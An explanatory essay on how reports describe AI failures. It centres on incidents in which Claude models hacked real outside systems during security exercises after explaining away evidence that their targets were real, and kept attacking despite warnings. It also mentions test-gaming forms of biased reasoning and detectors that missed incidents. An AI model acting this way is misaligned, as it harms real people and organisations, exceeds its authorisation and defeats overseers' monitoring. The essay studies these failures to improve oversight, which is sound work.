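Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic attributes their behaviour to two tendencies. The first is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. In these incidents, the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. The second is recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm.

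That sentence fits some of the cases better than others. Anthropic examined three of them in depth.

| Model | Response to signs that its surroundings were real | What made it stop or attack less |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Mostly treated them as part of the simulation | An outright statement that the system was on the public internet, or a very recent reminder of the limits of the exercise |
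| Internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real, but drew the wrong conclusion | Realising its mistake, though it usually kept going when researchers reran parts of the transcript |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised its target as a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack |

Opus 4.7 was mistaken about authorisation, but it did not discount the evidence that its target was real. A reader who looked for both tendencies might therefore exclude one of the cases the description is supposed to summarise. Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment of the fourth case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

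Anthropic's explanation also changed over the summer. On 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it treated the incidents as closer to operational failures and thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed "motivated reasoning". In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

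These explanations lead to different predictions. If Mythos 5 had only been mistaken, better evidence that the target was real should have stopped it. Anthropic reran the model from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan, and added signs that the target was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from 11 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent, the same as before. A reader of the July report would have expected clearer evidence to help much more than it did.

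### A fifth case

The incident that Anthropic left out took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs of a security exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. A reader might have only the September description to judge this new case by.

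A reader with the transcript of the most serious run would probably recognise the behaviour. Mythos 5 referred to the real people it was targeting as "personas" and kept finding reasons to think they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues concluded in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that the evidence supported motivated reasoning. The description therefore fit a case outside the set it came from, although the investigators already knew Anthropic's account and worked closely with the company.

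Before the run, the description would have helped much less. All four earlier incidents followed a configuration mistake, whereas AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. A reader who thought such a mistake was necessary would have expected no trouble. Even a reader who identified the exercise as risky could not have predicted which runs would go wrong, because the same model did nothing similar in the other 34 runs.

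The reader would also have to decide which reasoning counts as biased, and this depends on the evidence the model had. Järviniemi and colleagues made the judgement easier by listing 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the person in charge of the project was an AI. Human programmers who use such assistants keep these files too, so the file was not proof. Every invalid justification they found favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated. Carelessness alone would probably have also produced some mistakes that favoured the conclusion that the person was real.

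A reader can check whether a response matches at least one of the 15 items on this list. But a model can do harm without justifying it. AISI tested models in simulated continuations of the incident, and depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

Asking the model would not settle the matter either, because its answers can falsely reassure an overseer who doesn't also test what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues added facts to the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on to continue its task, suggesting that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but even with 16 it continued in every run. When they also added a section headed "DO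 NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

### Rates and records of events

Many reports give a rate for a named behaviour instead of describing how it happens. Anthropic built simulated tests of several behaviours related to the incidents. Its results include the following shares of runs.

| Model | Severely harmful action in a security exercise | Attempt to leave a closed test environment | Attack modelled on another company's incident |
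|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

A report could present any of these columns as the model's rate of recklessness. Mythos 5 is by far the worst in the first, Sonnet 4.6 is the worst in the second, and the third does not separate the models. On another test, which scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, slightly better than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A reader who saw only that score would not guess that Mythos 5 was twice as likely as Opus 4.8 to do something severely harmful in the first test.

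A rate is most useful for comparing versions of a model on the same test. The fall from 82 to 33 per cent between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is good evidence of improvement in that exercise. The absolute figures mean less, because the program that ran the exercise was designed to provoke misbehaviour, and the models that did harm correctly described the situation as fake in some way.

The name attached to a rate can also mislead. When Anthropic looked for milder biased reasoning in the training of Mythos 5, it sorted the flagged episodes into eight forms. The most common, at 42.1 per cent, was arguing that the tests would not check something. Giving up with a manufactured excuse made up 18.6 per cent, and guessing what the answer key contained made up 15.5 per cent. "This isn't real", the form that mattered in the incident, made up only 0.5 per cent. The overall rate of biased reasoning, about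 2 per cent of training episodes, therefore mostly reflects other forms.

A record of events avoids such names. The public entry for the fifth case, *Incident 1633* in the AI Incident Database, gives the date, the models and the number of unsanctioned actions. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in 10 of 122 runs (8 per cent). The rate was 21 per cent for Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs) and about 1 per cent for the other models combined (1 of 79). Counts like these are easy to verify and compare, but they do not help anyone recognise new cases.

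### Lists of criteria

A list of criteria could make a term like "biased reasoning" easier to apply. Psychiatrists have used such lists for decades, and one problem is that the same diagnosis can cover many different combinations of symptoms. The current American manual of mental disorders, the DSM-5, lists nine symptoms of major depression. *Depression sum-scores don't add up* explains that a diagnosis requires at least five, including either depressed mood or a marked loss of interest or pleasure. Of the 256 combinations of at least five symptoms, 29 include neither of these two, which leaves 227 that qualify.

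Post-traumatic stress disorder has far more. The DSM-5 divides most of its symptoms into four groups and requires at least one of five, one of two, two of seven and two of six. The numbers of ways to meet these requirements multiply:

31 × 3 × 120 × 57 = 636,120

*636,120 Ways to Have Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (Galatzer-Levy and Bryant, 2013) takes its title from the number of symptom combinations that meet the DSM-5 criteria for the disorder. The previous edition, DSM-IV, allowed 79,794. Galatzer-Levy and Bryant argue that the change made an already amorphous category even more amorphous.

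Such totals depend on how finely the symptoms are divided. For example, sleeping too little and sleeping too much count as one symptom of depression. *Depression sum-scores don't add up* gives roughly 1,000 combinations when some of these grouped symptoms are separated, and *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems* gives 16,400 for a finer division. In practice, patients also vary widely. *Methods for quantifying the heterogeneity of psychopathology* cites a sample of 3,703 outpatients with 1,030 different symptom profiles.

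The DSM-5 field trial results for depression seem to count against the idea that clinicians disagree more when a diagnosis can take more forms. Depression can take relatively few, yet *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* reports a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of only 0.28 between repeated diagnoses, which critics regarded as questionable. The criteria for depression can produce much better agreement when clinicians use a structured interview, working through the symptoms in a set way. *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* cites a kappa of 0.69 for depressive disorders diagnosed with such an interview.

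Agreement on post-traumatic stress disorder can be just as high, even with 2,800 times as many combinations. In *Psychometric properties of the German version of the clinician-administered PTSD scale*, clinicians assessed 87 people twice with a structured interview and reached the same diagnosis for 76 of them, a kappa of 0.70. These studies had different patients and clinicians, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the interview, but they show that the number of combinations alone does not determine how reliably people can apply a list.

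Similarly, a long list of features in a failure report may work well if readers know where in a transcript to look for each one and what counts as finding it. For "explains away evidence", readers would need instructions such as writing down what the model observed, what it concluded, and whether the opposite conclusion would explain the observation equally well. AISI's list provides some of this guidance by explaining why each of the 15 justifications is invalid.

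Even if reviewers agreed closely, the failures in the category could have different causes and need different remedies. Two clinicians can agree on a diagnosis for two patients who have only one symptom in common. Reviewers could likewise agree that Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 were both reckless, even though training both models to look harder for signs of a simulation would help only one of them.

### Descriptions joined to examples

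Readers often learn a category better from examples, but it matters how a report connects the examples to the description. In *Feature highlighting enhances learning of a complex natural-science category*, Miyatsu, Gouravajhala and colleagues (2019) taught people 12 types of rock. Like transcripts, rocks vary in many respects at once, and the boundaries between types can be fuzzy. In the first experiment, some people saw a short caption describing the key features under each photograph, and others saw only the name of the rock. The captions did not improve learning.

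In two further experiments, people saw the same descriptions linked to the relevant parts of each photograph. They were better at classifying rocks they had not seen before, both immediately and after two days, so the gain came from showing them what the words referred to. A description such as "explains away evidence" may have the same problem as the captions, because a reader can understand every word and still not see which sentence of a transcript it applies to.

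Later results were more mixed. *Effects of Feature Highlighting and Causal Explanations on Category Learning* (Meagher, McDaniel and Nosofsky, 2022) found that marking features did not always help people classify new rocks, but helped reliably when the types were easy to confuse and the marked features distinguished them well. Explaining why the rocks had these features added nothing. *When More Is Not Better* (Kang, Ha and Lee, 2023) compared marking features with giving a short test halfway through the lesson. The test improved learning of the rocks studied before and after it. Marking features did not add to this benefit and sometimes made learning worse.

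For a failure report, these studies suggest marking only the features that separate failures from similar successes, then giving readers a few unmarked cases to sort. This is an inference, because nobody in these experiments classified transcripts. But it would take little effort to try, and the writer could use readers' mistakes to find where the description is unclear. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had neither marked features nor a written description, and their scores still rose, though the study had no comparison group.

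Both incident investigations already use marked examples. Anthropic illustrates each form of biased reasoning with an excerpt and highlights the telling phrases, and AISI puts some of the key words in bold. AISI notes that it picked certain excerpts for their clarity. Choosing clear excerpts is reasonable when teaching a category, but they give readers a poor idea of how typical or obvious the behaviour is. Adding a few doubtful excerpts would help.

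### Written policies and trained detectors

An overseer can also have a program do the sorting, and developers build such programs in two main ways. They can write a policy and have a language model apply it to each case, which lets people inspect all the instructions. Or they can train a classifier on many cases that people have labelled, and those labels can convey distinctions that nobody has put into words.

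OpenAI released two models for the first method in October 2025. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, they read a policy at the time of use and decide how it applies to a text, so a developer only has to edit the policy to change the rule. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that both models had an F1 score of 0.83 on a public set of texts labelled for harmful content, compared with 0.80 for the much larger GPT-5.

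In a harder test, the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under every one. The larger model succeeded on 46.3 per cent of texts, and GPT-5 on 43.2 per cent. A model can score this low even if it is usually right about each policy. For example, with five policies and independent errors, a model that was right about each policy 86 per cent of the time would get all five right on about 47 per cent of texts (0.86⁵ ≈ 0.47). But for users who need every policy judged correctly, both models failed on more than half the texts.

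OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform a model that works from the policy, and recommends considering them for more complex risks. The labels must have supplied something the model did not get from the written policy. They may reflect real distinctions that the policy leaves out, or the labellers' habits, which a classifier would copy just as readily. The comparison is more than a year old, and newer models may well follow policies better. It also concerned harmful content, for which people can collect thousands of examples, whereas Anthropic had four incidents.

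The Claude incidents also provide a small test of detectors on real failures. Anthropic ran several detectors on the three transcripts it had studied in depth. One was a language model with written instructions, meant mainly to catch sabotage but also unusually reckless actions. Another decides whether to block risky actions in Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic also ran a group of classifiers that block cyberattacks. The table gives the share of actions each would have flagged or blocked.

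| Detector | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with instructions | about 1% | about 50% | flagged the incident |
| The same, without the tested model's reasoning | about 50% | not reported | did not flag the incident |
| Blocker of risky actions | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Cyberattack classifiers | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |

The first detector almost entirely missed the worst incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Removing the reasoning fixed this, but would have made the detector miss the internal model's incident, which it caught only because that model had written about the harm in its reasoning. Overseers who run the detector both with and without the reasoning and compare the results would catch all three incidents, but with more false alarms. A large difference between the two results would be a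 reason to look at a transcript.

The cyberattack classifiers did well in every case because they detect a broader category that is easier to define. They would stop almost any offensive hacking, including the exercises that testers want to run, so testers switch them off. Within security exercises, their precision in detecting these incidents would be very low. A detector can therefore be accurate for its own category but of little use for detecting the failure in question.

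### Raw cases alone

An overseer could read the cases instead of the description. Anthropic has published the whole Mythos 5 transcript, so others can do this for one of the incidents. The transcript contains 1,881 actions. At one minute per action, reading it would take more than 31 hours and would give detailed knowledge of only one run.

Raw cases let a reader check the writer's interpretation, which no summary allows. AISI's investigators used the original transcripts to rebuild the fifth case and test what would have changed the model's behaviour. But reading alone does not guarantee the right interpretation. Anthropic had the transcripts in July, when it gave the explanation it later withdrew. It changed its mind after reading them more closely, experimenting with edited transcripts, and examining the model's activations.

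A reader who sees only raw failures also cannot tell how they were chosen or what the successes look like. They would need some of the other 34 runs as well to learn what set the nine at AISI apart. Readers may also lack full access. The transcripts contained sensitive information, so only a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read them in full, while a larger group worked from redacted versions.

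### What an overseer can check

Each format makes some claims easy to check and leaves others hidden, so a report that combines several is harder to misread.

| Format | What an overseer can check | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for a named behaviour | Whether the rate changes between versions on the same test | Which behaviours the name covers |
| List of criteria | Whether a case meets each criterion, and whether other readers agree | Failures that meet none of the criteria |
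| Description with marked examples | Whether the marked passages support the description | How typical the examples are |
| Written policy applied by a model | The exact instructions, and the effect of changing them | Whether the model reads them as their author meant them |
| Trained classifier | How often it errs on labelled cases | Which features it responds to |
| Raw cases | Whether the writer interpreted them correctly | How common such cases are |

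Whatever a report's format, readers need to know what the writer examined so they can decide how much to rely on the conclusions. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, opened a recent review with this information. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they relied only on Anthropic's internal report and that their review was relatively lightweight. They add that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, and that it made no redactions.

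Failure reports could do the same with numbers. Suppose reviewers have 10,000 transcripts, and a description matches 200 of them. They read all 200 and find 140 failures, 40 successes and 20 cases on which they cannot agree. They also read 490 of the other 9,800 at random and find 2 failures, which suggests about 40 among all the transcripts that do not match. The report could then state:

- Precision = 140/200, or 0.70, rising to 0.80 if all the doubtful cases are failures
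- Coverage = 140/(140 + 40), or about 0.78, leaving out the doubtful cases

The coverage figure is much less certain than it looks. Finding 2 failures in 490 transcripts is compatible with about 5 to 144 failures among the 9,800, so the true coverage could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.97. To narrow this range, the reviewers would have to read many more transcripts that seem fine. Few people want to do that work, which may be why reports seldom estimate coverage.

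Anthropic's September report gives some of the necessary figures. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked some that also had internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that seemed most relevant, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four again is reassuring but not conclusive, because a scan with a 25 per cent chance of missing each serious incident would still find all four 32 per cent of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32).

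Doubtful cases deserve their own place in a report because averages hide them. Anthropic mentions that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, but readers would learn more from seeing the disputed passages. Järviniemi and colleagues set a good precedent. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of several comparisons because it recognised the simulations too often for them to trust the results, and they said so beside the affected charts. Writers could also give their description to a few people who haven't seen any of the cases, ask them to sort a fresh sample, and publish how much they agree. This would measure how precise the description is when readers use it.
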